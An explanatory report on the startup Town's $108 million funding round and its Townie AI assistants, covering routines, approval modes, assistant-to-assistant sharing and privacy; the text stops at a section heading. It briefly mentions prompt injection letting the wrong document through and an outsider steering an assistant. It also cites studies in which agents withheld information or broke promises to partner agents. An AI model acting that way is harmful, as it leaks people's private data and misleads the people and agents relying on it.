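# Town's $108 million funding round and its AI assistants that work together

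## What did Town announce in October 2026?

On 19 October 2026 Town, a San Francisco startup that sells AI assistants for office work, announced that it had raised $108 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The venture capital firms Forerunner Ventures and Menlo Ventures led the round. Town gives each customer a personal assistant, called a Townie, that connects to their email, calendar and documents. The company also announced features that extend the product from single users to whole teams. Different people's Townies can now send each other questions and hand over work, as Dina reported in *Town raises $108M at $1B valuation for AI assistants that team up* (2026).

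Townies can also email and text people outside the company, such as customers or job candidates. A team can now define a procedure for a task once, for everybody. In Dina's example, when a team changes how it prepares for sales calls, every sales representative's Townie follows the new version. According to Town, each Townie passes on only what its user would share, and asks that user for permission when needed.

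### The money

The October round was Town's third. Young companies that do not yet cover their costs usually fund their growth by selling shares to investors in stages. The first stage, a seed round, pays a small team to build the product. Town raised $18 million in its seed round, according to *Town*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies. A Series A is the first large round after that, when the product has found some users. A Series B is the second and normally pays for hiring and wider sales. Town announced a $55 million Series A on 3 June 2026 and its $108 million Series B four and a half months later, while startups commonly leave a year or more between the two. The three rounds total $181 million.

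A lead investor negotiates the price and terms of each round and usually puts in the most money. Other firms then join on those terms. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, led Town's Series A. Index Ventures had been in talks to lead the Series B before Forerunner and Menlo replaced it, as the newsletter Newcomer reported in September.

A valuation is the price that a funding round implies for the whole company, based on what investors pay for a small part of its shares. A pre-money valuation excludes the new cash, while a post-money valuation includes it. If Town's $1 billion valuation is post-money, $108 million of new shares is 10.8% of the company. If it is pre-money, Town was worth $1.108 billion after the deal, and the new shares are about 9.7%.

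Investors in subscription businesses also look at annual recurring revenue (ARR), the amount that current subscriptions would bring in over a full year. Jean-Denis Greze, Town's co-founder and chief executive, told the journalist Casey Newton that most customers pay $49 to $59 a month, in the August 2026 Platformer interview *Town's CEO on the self-organizing company*. A customer paying $49 a month adds $588 to ARR, even if they cancel after eight weeks.

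### How a Townie differs from a chatbot

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. This is enough for it to answer questions, summarise a contract or write a letter. In the simplest kind of chatbot, the user types a request, the model produces an answer, and nothing more happens until the user types again.

An AI agent is a language model with software tools that let it search a mailbox, read the results, find a free hour in a calendar and draft a reply. The model chooses each step based on the previous one. A connected assistant is an agent with standing access to one person's accounts, so the person does not have to paste in the relevant email every time. A Townie is a connected assistant. Town uses models from the major AI labs and chooses among them for each task, so any competitor willing to pay the same labs can have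 much of the same raw ability.

Unlike a chatbot, Town's assistant, called a Townie, can suggest work without being asked. New users must connect an email account and a calendar to sign up, as Lazarus explained in *Town's AI assistants learn your life* (2026). Within about five minutes, they see a short biography of themselves and three to five jobs that the Townie can do immediately. In Greze's example, the Townie offers to check the local market for new properties every morning for an estate agent, who presses a button to accept. Town calls repeating jobs like this routines. Users can also create a routine by describing it in ordinary language, revising it until it looks right, and setting it to run on a schedule or after a trigger, according to Town's documentation.

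Town chose this design because it thinks most people do not know what to ask for. Greze told Lazarus that even a user at the 80th percentile opens ChatGPT or Claude "at most three times a day". The figure is Greze's own and suits the company's case, but his explanation is plausible. He says people who are good at their jobs and short of time do not rebuild their habits around a new tool, especially one that cannot see their work.

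Newton asked Greze why a prompt box was the wrong way to bring people to AI, and Greze answered that maybe it was the right way. He said ChatGPT can also connect to a person's data, but the user has to find the setting. So the difference between a chatbot and a Townie is smaller than the marketing suggests, and is mostly that a Townie connects by default. The defaults differ for a business reason. Working across someone's accounts is expensive, so it suits a $49 subscription better than a free product for a billion people.

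### The founders and the June launch

Greze and Tony Vincent founded Town in late 2024. Greze, whose title at Town is "mayor", practised law for one year before running engineering at Dropbox, the file-storage company. He then spent about seven years as chief technology officer of Plaid, whose software links people's bank accounts to financial apps. While he was there, Plaid's annual recurring revenue grew from $10 million to more than $300 million, according to Town's recruiting page, *Come build the AI assistant that does the work*.

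Vincent, the chief product officer, came from Google, where he was a director of applied AI product. He had earlier founded Sold, which Dropbox bought, and Aspen, which Google bought. In a launch note on Product Hunt, a website where startups present new products, he described Town as his third attempt at the same idea. The first was Navigator, in 2019. For the second, his team at Google built an "AI teammate" and demonstrated it on stage at the company's developer conference in 2023. He wrote that either the technology or the timing was wrong each time.

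Greze told Newton that language models have been good enough to work across a person's email, messages, documents and company databases together only since November 2025. If so, Town spent its first year building for models that did not yet exist, and had about half a year with adequate ones before it opened to the public. That would help to explain why an idea that had failed twice looked ready in 2026. It also leaves Town without a long head start, because the models improved for everyone at once.

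The company stayed out of public view until 3 June 2026, when it launched the product and announced the Series A. Lazarus reported that it was then "approaching 10,000 users". This was a respectable number for a product that had just left private testing, but tiny compared with the billion users Greze attributes to ChatGPT.

### The first users

Greze described the typical customer to Lazarus as a "prosumer", someone who uses the product mainly for work but whose job and private life overlap. Work made up 70% to 80% of usage. Town's customers extended beyond knowledge workers, with a sizeable following among Australian plumbers. One plumber told the company that he receives 300 emails a day, and Town sorts the mix of emergencies, current jobs, potential clients and suppliers' bills in his inbox.

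Town (2026) gave more examples when it announced its June round. The owner of a small recruiting business tracks her candidates and leads through her Townie instead of a customer database. The director of an international nonprofit receives grant requests as photographs of handwritten notes in foreign languages. His Townie transcribes and translates each request, summarizes it, fills in the briefing sheet for the committee and adds the request to the queue.

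Greze had doubted that parents would pay for Town. One mother told him that she spends $75 on a manicure at least once a month, and that Town saves her far more time than the hour a manicure takes. When her children's sports club sends out a PDF of practices and games, she gives it to her Townie, which enters the dates in her calendar. She put the value at $600 a year, almost exactly what Town charges. Executive assistants are another large group of customers, probably among the top three, according to Greze. They use Town for scheduling and expenses, the parts of their job they like least, and for first drafts in the voice of the manager they support. Greze conceded that an executive assistant who works faster might support three managers instead of two, and that companies might then employ fewer executive assistants.

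Most of these people receive their work through the inbox, in small pieces, and have no technical department to automate it. Greze and Vincent (2026) described the same kind of customer in *Walking Alongside*, an essay for the launch: the executive coach with 15 clients, the owner of a 15-person firm, and the teacher with a dozen parents to answer in the evening. They complained that AI so far had rewarded people with hours to spend on prompts and settings.

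The stories come from Town and its chief executive, who had an incentive to choose the happiest customers, and none includes a measurement of the time saved. Newton's own trial is a useful check. He was setting up a new company that summer, and he was impressed that Town identified within minutes that he was looking for studio space, negotiating a network deal and preparing a first episode. He was indifferent to the assistant itself, a cartoon finch named Rufus.

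### From one person to a team

In June, Town was a product for individuals. Its founders, Greze and Vincent, emphasized this, writing "Your Townie works for you. Just you," and calling the relationship private. In *Investing in Town*, lead investor a16z likewise placed personal assistants among the defining kinds of consumer software of the next decade. But the June announcement already listed team features among the uses for the new money, and customers were asking for them. One customer, who admired the short files Town keeps on each person a user deals with, proposed merging everybody's files into a single customer database for the company.

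Greze liked the idea but immediately saw a privacy problem. One employee's file on a contact might record that the two are discussing a job at the contact's company, which the employer shouldn't see. In August he told Newton that a shared knowledge base for teams was "coming out very soon", and that the hard part was keeping private matters out of it. He expected small firms to adopt such tools first, because three people who trust each other can decide in one conversation whether to share what is in their email, while a large corporation has privacy rules that make that harder.

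In the October announcement, Greze explained the reasoning for the team product. "AI has made each of us faster on our own," he said, and the next step was to do the same for teams. The idea is that a person with a good assistant soon runs into delays the assistant can't remove, because the answer is in a colleague's inbox or the next step is a colleague's to take. Assistants that can ask each other directly might shorten those delays.

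The first half of that thesis goes further than Greze did in August, when he estimated that AI touches perhaps 10% or 20% of the toil in a knowledge worker's job and said it had not yet changed much about how people work outside customer support, programming and a few creative fields. By that estimate, individuals have yet to see most of the speed-up AI could give them. The case for a team product therefore has to be that waiting on colleagues already wastes enough time to be worth tackling now, and that a Townie has enough of its user's knowledge to answer for them.

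## How does a Townie learn about one person and act for them?

A Townie learns about its user mostly from the email and calendar that the user must connect at sign-up. The user also names the Townie and gets an email address for it, such as alex@town.com, where they can send requests or forward messages. Greze told Platformer that Town then reads a sample of recent emails, searches the web for the person and shows a first profile after 30 seconds to a minute. He accepts some loss of accuracy for this speed because the profile is what first convinces people that the product understands them. Newton got his in about 90 seconds, but Greze guessed that most people get a slower and rougher one because there is less about them online. Over the following week, Town builds a much fuller profile in the background, at considerable cost.

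In The Rundown University's *How to Use Town AI*, a hands-on tutorial from October 2026, the tester found that the Google connection let Town send mail, change calendar events and work with files in Drive, as well as read the user's data. Town had also preselected four routines to sort the inbox, brief the user each morning, brief them before meetings and deal with loose ends. The tester turned all four off, but a busy person clicking through the setup would probably leave them on.

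### The personal wiki

Town keeps what it has gathered about a user in a personal wiki of 5 to 20 pages. The wiki centres on a profile of the user's job, main contacts, recurring projects and writing habits, including their usual sign-off. Users can open and correct the profile, according to Town's help page *Profiles*. They can also tell the Townie a preference, such as not to schedule anything before 10 a.m. or always to copy their manager on budget updates. The Townie adds it to the profile and applies it from then on, whether the user writes from the web app, Slack or WhatsApp.

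A Townie learns by taking notes. Every customer's Townie uses the same language model, but with each task Town also gives the model text about that particular user. Mistakes are fairly easy to fix because the user can read and change the notes, but a wrong note can spoil one task after another until somebody notices it.

Greze credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others with the idea behind the wiki, which is to have a model turn documents into a knowledge base. Town originally hid the wiki from users, but made it visible after discovering that people love reading about themselves.

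Town calls its files on a user's contacts "People". Greze's example is a contact called Alice. Her file records that the user has known her for seven years, mostly professionally, and helped her get a job three years ago. It also records what the two are working on now, and that the user opens emails to her with "Hi" and she writes back "What's up?", so that a draft to Alice needn't sound like one to a client.

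Alice may never have heard of Town, but the company's *Privacy Policy* allows it to process personal information about the people its users correspond with. Town may use this information to provide and improve its service, and may combine the information it receives from users with data from public sources and data brokers.

Deciding when a note should lead to action is harder. Vincent wrote in his Product Hunt launch note about a founder who observes Shabbat and once mentioned in passing that he goes offline on Fridays. Town built him a Saturday-night briefing without being asked. A commenter admired this and asked how Town decides whether to act on such a remark or just save it. A wrong guess would have given the founder one unwanted briefing, but acting unasked on a client's meeting could do real damage.

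### Live search instead of an index

Greze describes the wiki as a map. Its twenty pages can't hold all the facts of somebody's working life, but its entries refer to particular emails and calendar events, which the Townie looks up when the user asks for something. The Townie also uses federated search, which means it sends a query to several separate search engines and uses the results. Town relies on the search engines already built into Gmail, Google Calendar and Notion. The Townie can also search Google Drive, Slack and Dropbox if the user has connected them, according to *Assistant*, another of Town's help pages.

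Town could instead build a full index by copying every message and document to its own servers and building a search engine over the copy. Greze rejects this because it would be very expensive and because customers don't want a second copy of all their email. Town keeps the material it retrieves for a task, but only for a limited time.

Live search also lets a Townie find a new email as soon as Gmail can, and it keeps existing access rules in place. Front, which makes software for handling customer messages in shared inboxes, explains in *How to enable and use the Town integration* that Town connects through each employee's own sign-in. A Townie can therefore find only the conversations that its user could already open. With a central index, Town would also have to copy those permissions and keep them up to date.

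The drawback is that a Townie can search only as well as the services it relies on. If a service's search matches only words, a query for "delay" may miss an email about pushing back the launch, which an index of Town's own could find by matching meaning. The model can try again with other words, but every attempt takes time and money. Search works worst for questions about a whole archive. To work out which clients have gradually stopped writing over two years, the Townie would need to look at all the mail, but a search returns only the best matches.

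The wiki makes up for some of this, because a People file gives the Townie a name and a current project to search for. But Town builds the wiki from a sample, so an old contact may not appear in it. Live search is probably better for someone preparing for this week's meetings, while a lawyer who needs every email about a contract would want the index.

### Routines and their modes

A Townie does much of its work through routines, which run while the user is doing something else. Town's *How It Works*, a help page from April 2026 that still called them "workflows", describes four parts of a routine. The trigger starts the routine and can be a new email, a set time, a message to the Townie or a click. The instructions describe the job in ordinary language, or in code for users who can write it. The tools are the individual actions the routine may take, such as searching mail, adding a label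 or deleting an event. The mode determines how much the routine may do without asking.

A routine's list of tools limits it more firmly than its instructions do, because the model can misread an instruction not to delete anything, but it can't delete anything without a deletion tool.

In an example from Town's *Building Routines*, a user asks for a routine that spots receipts and invoices, extracts the vendor and amount, and labels the emails. The Townie sets it to run on every incoming email. The user then asks it to archive the emails too and tests it on two of yesterday's receipts. After seeing the result, they add an exception that keeps anything over $500 in the inbox. This is a pleasant way to build a routine, but it runs on real email from the first version, so any early mistakes affect the user's actual inbox.

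Town's spring documentation offered three modes:

- **Read-only:** the routine can analyse but change nothing.
- **Approval required:** the routine prepares the work, then stops before a sensitive action and sends the user a notification with buttons to approve or reject it.
- **Autonomous:** the routine acts immediately.

Users could also combine autonomous steps with steps that need approval. In the June version of Town's *Routines*, a payment tracker fills in a spreadsheet by itself but waits for approval before chasing a customer about an overdue invoice. Town wrote that most people started by requiring approval, then let a routine run autonomously once they trusted it.

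By late October this had changed. In the new version of Town's *Routines*, a routine either runs on its own or checks with the user before it sends or acts. The tester at The Rundown University couldn't find the read-only mode in the routine builder, though some of Town's documentation still described it. The builder offered an autonomous mode and one that needed approval, labelled "Human in the Loop". It also required five built-in tools, including one that runs code.

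The default approval setting has also changed. In the June launch note, Vincent promised "approval-required defaults". According to Town's *Trust & Security* as of the end of October, routines start on Auto and run without asking for approval. Users who want to review actions that other people would see have to switch to Human in the Loop. Auto is also the default when users talk to the Townie themselves. In those conversations, the Townie does what the user explicitly asked for and checks first if an action goes further or looks unsafe.

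The change makes sense because a routine that waits for a click every morning still needs the user's attention. But beginners have lost the simplest way to watch a routine work without risk. They can come close by enabling only the tools that read, though this requires the kind of adjustment to settings that Town wanted to spare them.

### Which model does the work

Town (2026) lists one primary model provider for the assistant and its routines, as of a May update. Town's software uses routing rules to send certain kinds of requests to models from OpenAI or Google's Gemini family. Some requests go through Amazon's Bedrock or OpenRouter, which both offer models from many developers. Separate models generate the Townie's picture and voice.

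One supplier therefore appears to handle most of the work, and some of the others serve as backups. The company does not specify its routing rules. Cost is probably a factor, because a small, cheap model can recognise a newsletter, while replying to an angry client requires a better one.

### A meeting briefing from trigger to result

One of Town's sample instructions asks the Townie to research the attendees whenever a meeting invitation arrives and to send the user a brief. A run would go roughly like this:

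1. The invitation lands in the inbox and triggers the routine. Town gives the model the instructions, the relevant parts of the wiki and the permitted tools.
2. The model reads the calendar event to get the time and the guests.
3. It looks up each guest's People file, then searches Gmail for recent messages about the work they share with the user.
4. It searches the web for each guest's job and company.
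5. It writes the brief and emails it to the user. This needs no approval, because the brief goes to nobody else.

Newton called his own briefings "really good". The Rundown University's tester ran a stricter check, using a calendar event and three emails with traps in them, all about an invented project. One email replaced an earlier launch date and mentioned a discount that nobody had approved. Another asked to move the meeting from 10 to 11 a.m., though the calendar still had it at 10. The Townie got these details right and linked to its sources. The tester then moved the event to 11 and sent a fourth email confirming the change. When asked to look again, the Townie reread everything and corrected the brief.

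This is good evidence that live search picks up changes, but weaker evidence of judgement, because the tester wrote a long prompt identifying the emails by subject line and warning that a requested change does not replace a booked time. Few users would write such a prompt before a routine meeting. The tester also tried to save the task as a routine, but it failed twice with an error before producing anything. The tester had kept the routine disabled except for these manual runs, and could not tell whether that caused the errors.

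Greze described a worse failure, in which nothing crashed. A Townie preparing a user for a meeting researched the other person online and wrote the briefing about somebody else with the same name and a similar job. The user concluded that none of the Townie's notes could be trusted, which is a fair reaction, since a confident briefing about the wrong person looks just like a correct one.

Town changed the product so that when a Townie finds two people with the same name and can't tell which one is coming, it includes both biographies and tells the user it isn't sure. The user can usually tell at a glance which person it is. Greze has found that people forgive a product that shows when it is uncertain.

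The fix works when the search turns up both people. If it turns up only the wrong one, nothing in the results signals a mistake. The same weakness affects Greze's general rule that a Townie should act when it is sure and ask when it is not. He introduced it to prevent what he calls "egg on face", such as a Townie that gets daylight saving time wrong and proposes a meeting an hour off. In both cases the model was wrong without detecting any uncertainty. The rule matters more now that Auto is the default, because the user sees fewer actions before they happen.

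### Why a Townie has a name and a face

Every Townie has a name, a personality and a cartoon body. Greze's is Ivy, a fox with a satchel and silver fur that is a joke about his prematurely grey hair, as Fortune (2026) reported. Greze and Vincent call the names and faces one of their earliest and most deliberate design decisions. They place Townies in a tradition of imaginary companions that includes Mickey Mouse and Hobbes, the tiger in *Calvin and Hobbes*. They expect the AI product that feels most like a relationship to win.

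Greze made a more practical case to Newton. A Townie changes as its user tells it what they like, so he thinks of the user as nurturing a "being", and people find it natural to give one a name and a face. He avoids the word "assistant" because it brings to mind an executive assistant, while a new word lets people form new expectations. "Coworker" doesn't fit either, since about 30% of what his own Townie does is family business between him and his wife.

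Newton replied that this way of talking irritates people who don't want anyone to treat software as a person. He asked whether Town would ever show customers a picture of their Townie crying when they tried to cancel. Greze said no and called it a dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into a choice that suits the company. He didn't want anyone to feel guilty about a program: "It's software. It's there to help you. It doesn't have human rights."

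That answer rules out one abuse but doesn't address most of the objection. Greze can call a Townie both a being and mere software if "relationship" only describes how the user feels. But that feeling is what the critics worry about, and Town tries to create it. A customer who is fond of a fox may keep paying even if it never cries. They may also check its work less carefully than a program's, which is risky because the product sometimes briefs people about the wrong person.

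Neither side offers much evidence. Greze and Vincent appeal to decades of research linking good relationships to health and happiness, but they give no reason to think this research applies to relationships with software. Newton's indifference to his own Townie at least suggests that the character is optional.

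## How do the assistants of different people work together?

Before October 2026, a Townie could use only what its own user had access to, so users still had to email colleagues with questions and wait for a reply. Town has announced the rules for exchanges between Townies but has given few technical details. Its documentation of older features gives a fair idea of how the exchanges probably work.

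### Questions and handovers

Townies exchange information when one asks another a question, but a handover also moves the work to a new owner. For example, a sales representative who has closed a deal might hand the customer's setup to a colleague, whose Townie then needs the contract, the deadline and any promises the representative made by phone. Town already keeps each piece of work in its own thread, so a handover probably opens a thread for the new owner and adds the background.

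Each Townie brings decisions back to its own user, as Dina reported. A colleague's Townie can presumably propose that someone take over an account, but can't accept on that person's behalf.

The rule that a Townie shares only what its user would share is hard to apply, because few people have written down what they would share and with whom. A setting controls who can ask a Townie for help. According to Town, it starts on Auto in group threads with people the user trusts, while in other group threads only the user can ask. The model still has to judge what to share, based on the request and its notes on the user and the person asking.

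A Townie asks its user when it is unsure, and Town has a way to make it ask less often. Greze described it in *Jean-Denis Greze on why Town's agent can't send email* (2026), an interview published by WorkOS, which sells login software. After a user has approved about ten actions of the same kind, such as forwarding certain emails to the billing department, Town offers to stop asking. The user has to click to agree, because Greze doesn't want the AI to change its own permissions. If the user edited or discarded half of the drafts, Town never makes the offer.

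Town may or may not use the same method for questions between Townies. It would suit routine questions, but even if sharing ten delivery dates did no harm, sharing the eleventh might, because that customer could have asked to keep it secret.

### A delivery date, step by step

Suppose Priya, a sales representative, gets an email from a clinic asking when its 30 monitors will arrive. Her records give 12 November as a provisional date. Omar, in operations, learned yesterday that the supplier has moved the shipment to 19 November. He hasn't told sales yet, because he is still trying to get faster freight.

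| Step | Described by Town or inferred |
|---|---|
| The clinic's email triggers a routine, and Priya's Townie searches her mail and the customer database. | Described |
| It finds only a provisional date and picks Omar as the person to ask. | Inferred; Town describes the files on colleagues, but not this use of them |
| It sends a question to Omar's Townie. | Described, except for the form of the message |
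| Omar's Townie searches his mail and finds the supplier's message. | Inferred; Town describes such searches for the user, but not for a colleague |
| It judges whether Omar would share the new date with Priya. | The rule is described, the way of judging is inferred |
| If unsure, it asks Omar, who allows the date but not the supplier's name. | Asking is described, partial permission is inferred |
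| Priya's Townie receives the date and drafts a reply for her to send. | Receiving an answer and drafting are described, the sequence is inferred |
| It corrects the date in the customer database. | Inferred; Town connects to several such databases |

How much time this saves depends mostly on whether a Townie can share its user's information without asking, so protecting that information more carefully means more waiting. If Omar's Townie may answer by itself, Priya can have her reply within minutes. If it has to ask Omar and he is in a meeting until four, she waits until four, much as she would have with an ordinary message. Omar still saves some effort, because he only has to press a button instead of looking up the shipment.

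Omar's case is also deliberately awkward. The new date is true, relevant and not secret from colleagues, but he might want to wait another day before a customer hears it. His Townie can find the date in his inbox, but probably not his reason for waiting. In that case, a Townie that answers at once would follow the company's usual practice but do something Omar would not have done.

The exchange can also fail to start if the first assistant doesn't detect that something is missing. If Priya's database had shown 12 November without the word "provisional", her Townie would have had no reason to check the date with anybody, and would have drafted a confident reply with the wrong date.

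### Customers, partners and job candidates

The clinic has no Townie, so Priya's has to communicate with it by email or text. That is a large change from August, when Greze told Platformer that Town gave its agent no tool for emailing outsiders because sending automatically was "quite dangerous". A person had to approve any chain of actions that would take information outside Town. Greze told WorkOS that he would accept a less powerful product to get a "smaller blast radius". When the agent only drafts an email, the user can fix a silly draft by editing a couple of sentences before it reaches the customer.

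By the end of October, users could list people or whole domains that their Townie may email without approval for each message. Town says the list is off by default. Priya could let her Townie answer the clinic directly while it still drafted replies to everyone else. Greze had said he expected to become somewhat more aggressive as the models improved. An opt-in list is a cautious way to do that because it limits who can receive a mistaken email, although it doesn't restrict what the Townie writes to them.

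Helping people deal with outsiders, such as clients, is close to the product's original purpose. Town's first product was AI for people who prepare tax returns. Town made good progress on the returns but never found a way to sell them. The team noticed that tax preparers also spent a lot of time setting up calls, answering nearly the same questions from every client, and working out before a meeting what the client had wanted two weeks earlier. They built a prototype to help with this work in two weeks and had about 20 daily users within days of putting it online.

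Greze argues for automating such correspondence because it is repetitive. He told WorkOS that most of a recruiter's or salesperson's replies fit 10 to 15 templates, which a Townie can infer from old mail. The Townie has to distinguish messages that a standard reply can answer, such as a job candidate's request for another interview time, from those that need a person, such as a candidate's question about why the salary is lower than advertised.

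### When a team changes its way of working

A shared workflow passes instructions, rather than facts, from one person to another. If the head of sales decides that every call needs a check of the customer's open complaints, each representative's Townie should include the check from then on. Without the feature, the head of sales would send a memo and each representative would have to change their own routine.

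Town's *Teams*, a guide to its features for groups, describes several ways to do this, and they treat changes differently:

- An installable routine is a blueprint that each member runs on their own account and their own data. Everyone gets a separate copy.
- A group routine runs on the team's account as a single instance that members can edit together, for example to sort incoming support tickets.
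- A skill is a written practice, such as how to talk to customers, that every member's Townie consults when it seems relevant. It has no trigger.

The sales example is most like a skill, because the team writes a skill once and every Townie uses it. A group routine also changes for everybody at once, but it works on the team's data rather than each representative's mail. An installable routine would need a way to update the copies that members already have.

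By default, only the team's owners and administrators can create skills, which makes sense because a mistake in a skill reaches every Townie as fast as an improvement does. If the new instruction sends Townies to the wrong folder for complaints, 40 representatives will go into their calls unaware of their customers' problems. A Townie may also fail to apply a good instruction, because the model decides whether a skill is relevant. A routine runs whenever something triggers it, so a manager who needs the check before every call would be safer with a routine.

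### Why private files cannot simply be merged

A Townie that works for one person can show that person anything it finds. Once two people are involved, it matters who may see each fact. A team of ten has 90 pairings of someone who knows something and someone else who might ask for it, and the right answer can differ for each. For example, Omar might tell Priya the new delivery date, tell his manager the date and the reason, and tell the intern neither.

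This is why Greze could not pool everyone's contact files, as his customer had suggested. Doing so would have put one employee's talks about a new job into the company's customer list. He told Platformer that instructing the model to leave out personnel matters is not enough, because it might misjudge a document and put people's salaries in a spreadsheet. Removing the sensitive sentences may not be enough either, because a shared list that only records who writes to whom could show that an engineer has exchanged 14 emails with a rival's recruiter this month.

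Greze has two answers. His answer for now is to build the team's wiki only from data that people have deliberately connected at team level, and to take nothing from individual inboxes. He calls this the traditional answer for business software. If people set it up carefully, they can predict what it will reveal. When a team connects a tool such as Notion, everyone gets the same access as the account that signed in, so Town warns against using an administrator's account. The drawback is that the wiki misses whatever nobody thought to connect. Newton wanted an agent to find his new company's formation documents in his email, but this method would leave them there until he moved them himself.

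Later, a model could read far more, including contracts, personnel files and financial documents, and decide under the company's privacy policy what may enter the shared library. Greze expects developers to train models specially for this, and put it about five years away. He conceded that it sounds frightening today, when a model might invent something or a prompt injection might cause it to let the wrong document through. A model that classifies 99.9% of documents correctly would still misplace ten out of 10,000, possibly including the salary list.

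In the interview with WorkOS, published the same month, Greze was more optimistic. He expected people to set policies for their agents within two or three years and then let the agents decide what to release. His example was a salesperson looking for an introduction to a customer's finance chief. A model inside each colleague's inbox would share only a score for how well that colleague knows the finance chief. The salesperson would learn that three colleagues score about 0.9, without seeing any of their emails.

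The score can reveal private information, although WorkOS presents it as something nobody would object to sharing. People probably wouldn't mind sharing their score for a customer's finance chief, but a score of 0.9 for a competitor's head of hiring reveals the job search that the company was trying to keep out of the shared list. A high score for an employment lawyer could be worse. So the model would have to judge each relationship as well as each email.

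The October features already rely on some of this judgement, well ahead of either forecast. A company library would need more of it, because a mistake there would stay for everyone to find. When a Townie answers one colleague's question, it can check with its user first, and a mistake reveals one fact to one person.

Greze's expectation that small firms will go first applies most to this kind of library. He considers the risk negligible for three people who trust each other and agree to let the software read their email. He is probably right that small firms will go first. They also have more to gain, since he estimates that only about 1% of companies use a tool like Notion to organize what they know. But he understates the risk. If one of the three owns the company, the two employees may find it hard to refuse. Their inboxes also contain messages from clients and job applicants, who have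 no say in the decision.

### Two other ways to arrange agents

A company could avoid exchanges between assistants by giving everyone the same one, which Town also offers. Anyone in a customer's Slack workspace can ask a shared assistant questions. Town calls this assistant anonymous because it belongs to no single member. It can use only the tools that administrators allow. A shared assistant is simpler to run, and two people who ask it about the holiday policy will probably get the same answer. But it can't read Omar's inbox, so it would have no information about the monitor delay until he recorded it somewhere shared.

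Administrators can also let the shared assistant search a system that members can't open themselves. Priya might then ask it for a delivery date from the purchasing system without seeing what the company pays for each monitor. That is useful if the assistant gives her only the date, but here too the company relies on a model to withhold everything else. A shared assistant therefore has the same privacy problem when it can see more than the person asking.

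In the other arrangement, several agents work for one user. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a system. A lead agent splits a research question into parts, gives each part to a different agent to search separately, and combines the results. On Anthropic's own research test, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. It also processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

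These agents all serve the same person, so they don't need to keep information from each other. The developer splits them up to work faster and can merge them again if the split doesn't help. Priya's and Omar's Townies are separate because they serve different people, and merging them would give one employee access to the other's mail.

### Common standards for agents

Software needs an agreed format to exchange requests, and two open standards provide one. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models with tools and data. A company that supports it runs an MCP server, which gives the model a list of available actions, such as searching conversations, and carries out the ones the model requests. Google introduced Agent2Agent in April 2025 for communication between agents from different makers. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can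 do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task and follow the task's progress. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, took over Agent2Agent in June 2025, and a fund within the foundation took over MCP that December.

Agent2Agent would fit Town's design well. It lets agents cooperate without revealing their memory or tools to each other, and a task can be paused and marked as needing more input. Omar's Townie could pause Priya's request this way while it waited for him to approve the answer. The standard handles the messaging but not the judgment of whether Omar would want to share the date.

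Customers can connect their own tools to Town through MCP servers, according to Town, and Front connects its shared inboxes this way. Town is not known to use Agent2Agent. It has little need to within one company, because it runs the Townies at both ends and can use any format. For outsiders it has chosen email and text, which reach all of them, including the many who have no agent. A common standard would be more useful if the clinic had an assistant from another maker, because two agents that correspond in ordinary emails each have to guess what the other has agreed to.

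### Do teams of agents do better than one?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of a single agent with teams of agents. It covers four kinds of team, models from three families, and 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and limit on computation, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

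The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a question at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. In a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. WorkBench tests office tasks much like a Townie's, involving email, calendars and customer records. The best team did only slightly better on it than a single agent.

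Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task's problems alone. Teams whose agents worked independently, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Town doesn't describe a coordinating agent, but it says decisions come back to a person, who can do some of the same checking.

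These results reflect poorly on agent teams in office work, but they only partly apply to Town. The single agent in these tests had access to everything the team had. In Priya's company, no single agent is allowed to read both inboxes, so the usual alternative to two Townies is an email to Omar. The two Townies can do worse than one agent with full access and still be quicker than that email.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) studied a situation closer to Town's in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In their 65 tasks, each agent in a group knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group could find the right answer only by combining those facts. Across 15 models, groups answered 30.1% of the tasks correctly, while a single agent that received all the facts answered 80.7% correctly. The agents tended to settle on what they already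 had in common, without considering what another agent might know but hadn't mentioned. Priya's Townie would make the same mistake if it trusted the date in her database and never contacted Omar's Townie.

Her question is easier than these tasks in one respect, because it is a request for a particular fact from a particular person. Handovers are harder, and *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) describes how they go wrong. It covers more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work, from seven different systems, and sorts the failures into 14 types. Some came from badly designed roles or weak checking of the result, and others from how the agents dealt with each other. In one run, an agent had the information that a login required a phone number but didn't pass it to the agent in charge, which kept trying other details until the task failed.

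Khatua and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation in *CooperBench*, a set of more than 600 programming tasks. Two agents each had to add a different feature to the same software without spoiling the other's work, and could send each other messages. They succeeded about 30% less often than one agent adding both features. Many messages were vague, late or wrong. Even when the messages were clear, agents broke promises or misunderstood their partner's plans.

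All four experiments used older, weaker models, so their success rates are probably too low for late 2026. Better models would not necessarily make teams more attractive, because a single agent would improve too. The results about what goes wrong are more useful for Town. Two Townies have few chances to misunderstand each other over a question with a short factual answer, such as a delivery date, but many more during a week-long handover that depends on both sides keeping their promises.

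## How safe is it to let the assistants share information and act?

Greze sorts a Townie's failures into three kinds. In a privacy failure, the wrong person sees something, and in a security failure, an outsider steers the assistant. The third kind, "egg on face", covers embarrassing mistakes such as booking a meeting an hour off. In August 2026 he told Platformer that embarrassing mistakes make customers the unhappiest. He said Town had done so much engineering to prevent the other two kinds that "we just don't get issues there".

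That is weak evidence of safety, because leaks are much harder to notice than embarrassing mistakes. A client who joins a call an hour early complains at once, but an employee may never learn that the wrong colleague saw their salary. Greze also made his claim two months before Town announced that Townies could question each other. Outsiders can't easily check it, because Town's *Terms of Service* forbid customers to probe the product for weaknesses without the company's written consent. Such clauses are common in software, but this one leaves buyers to rely mostly on Town's own account of its safeguards and on experiments with other agents.

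### What Town keeps and who else receives it

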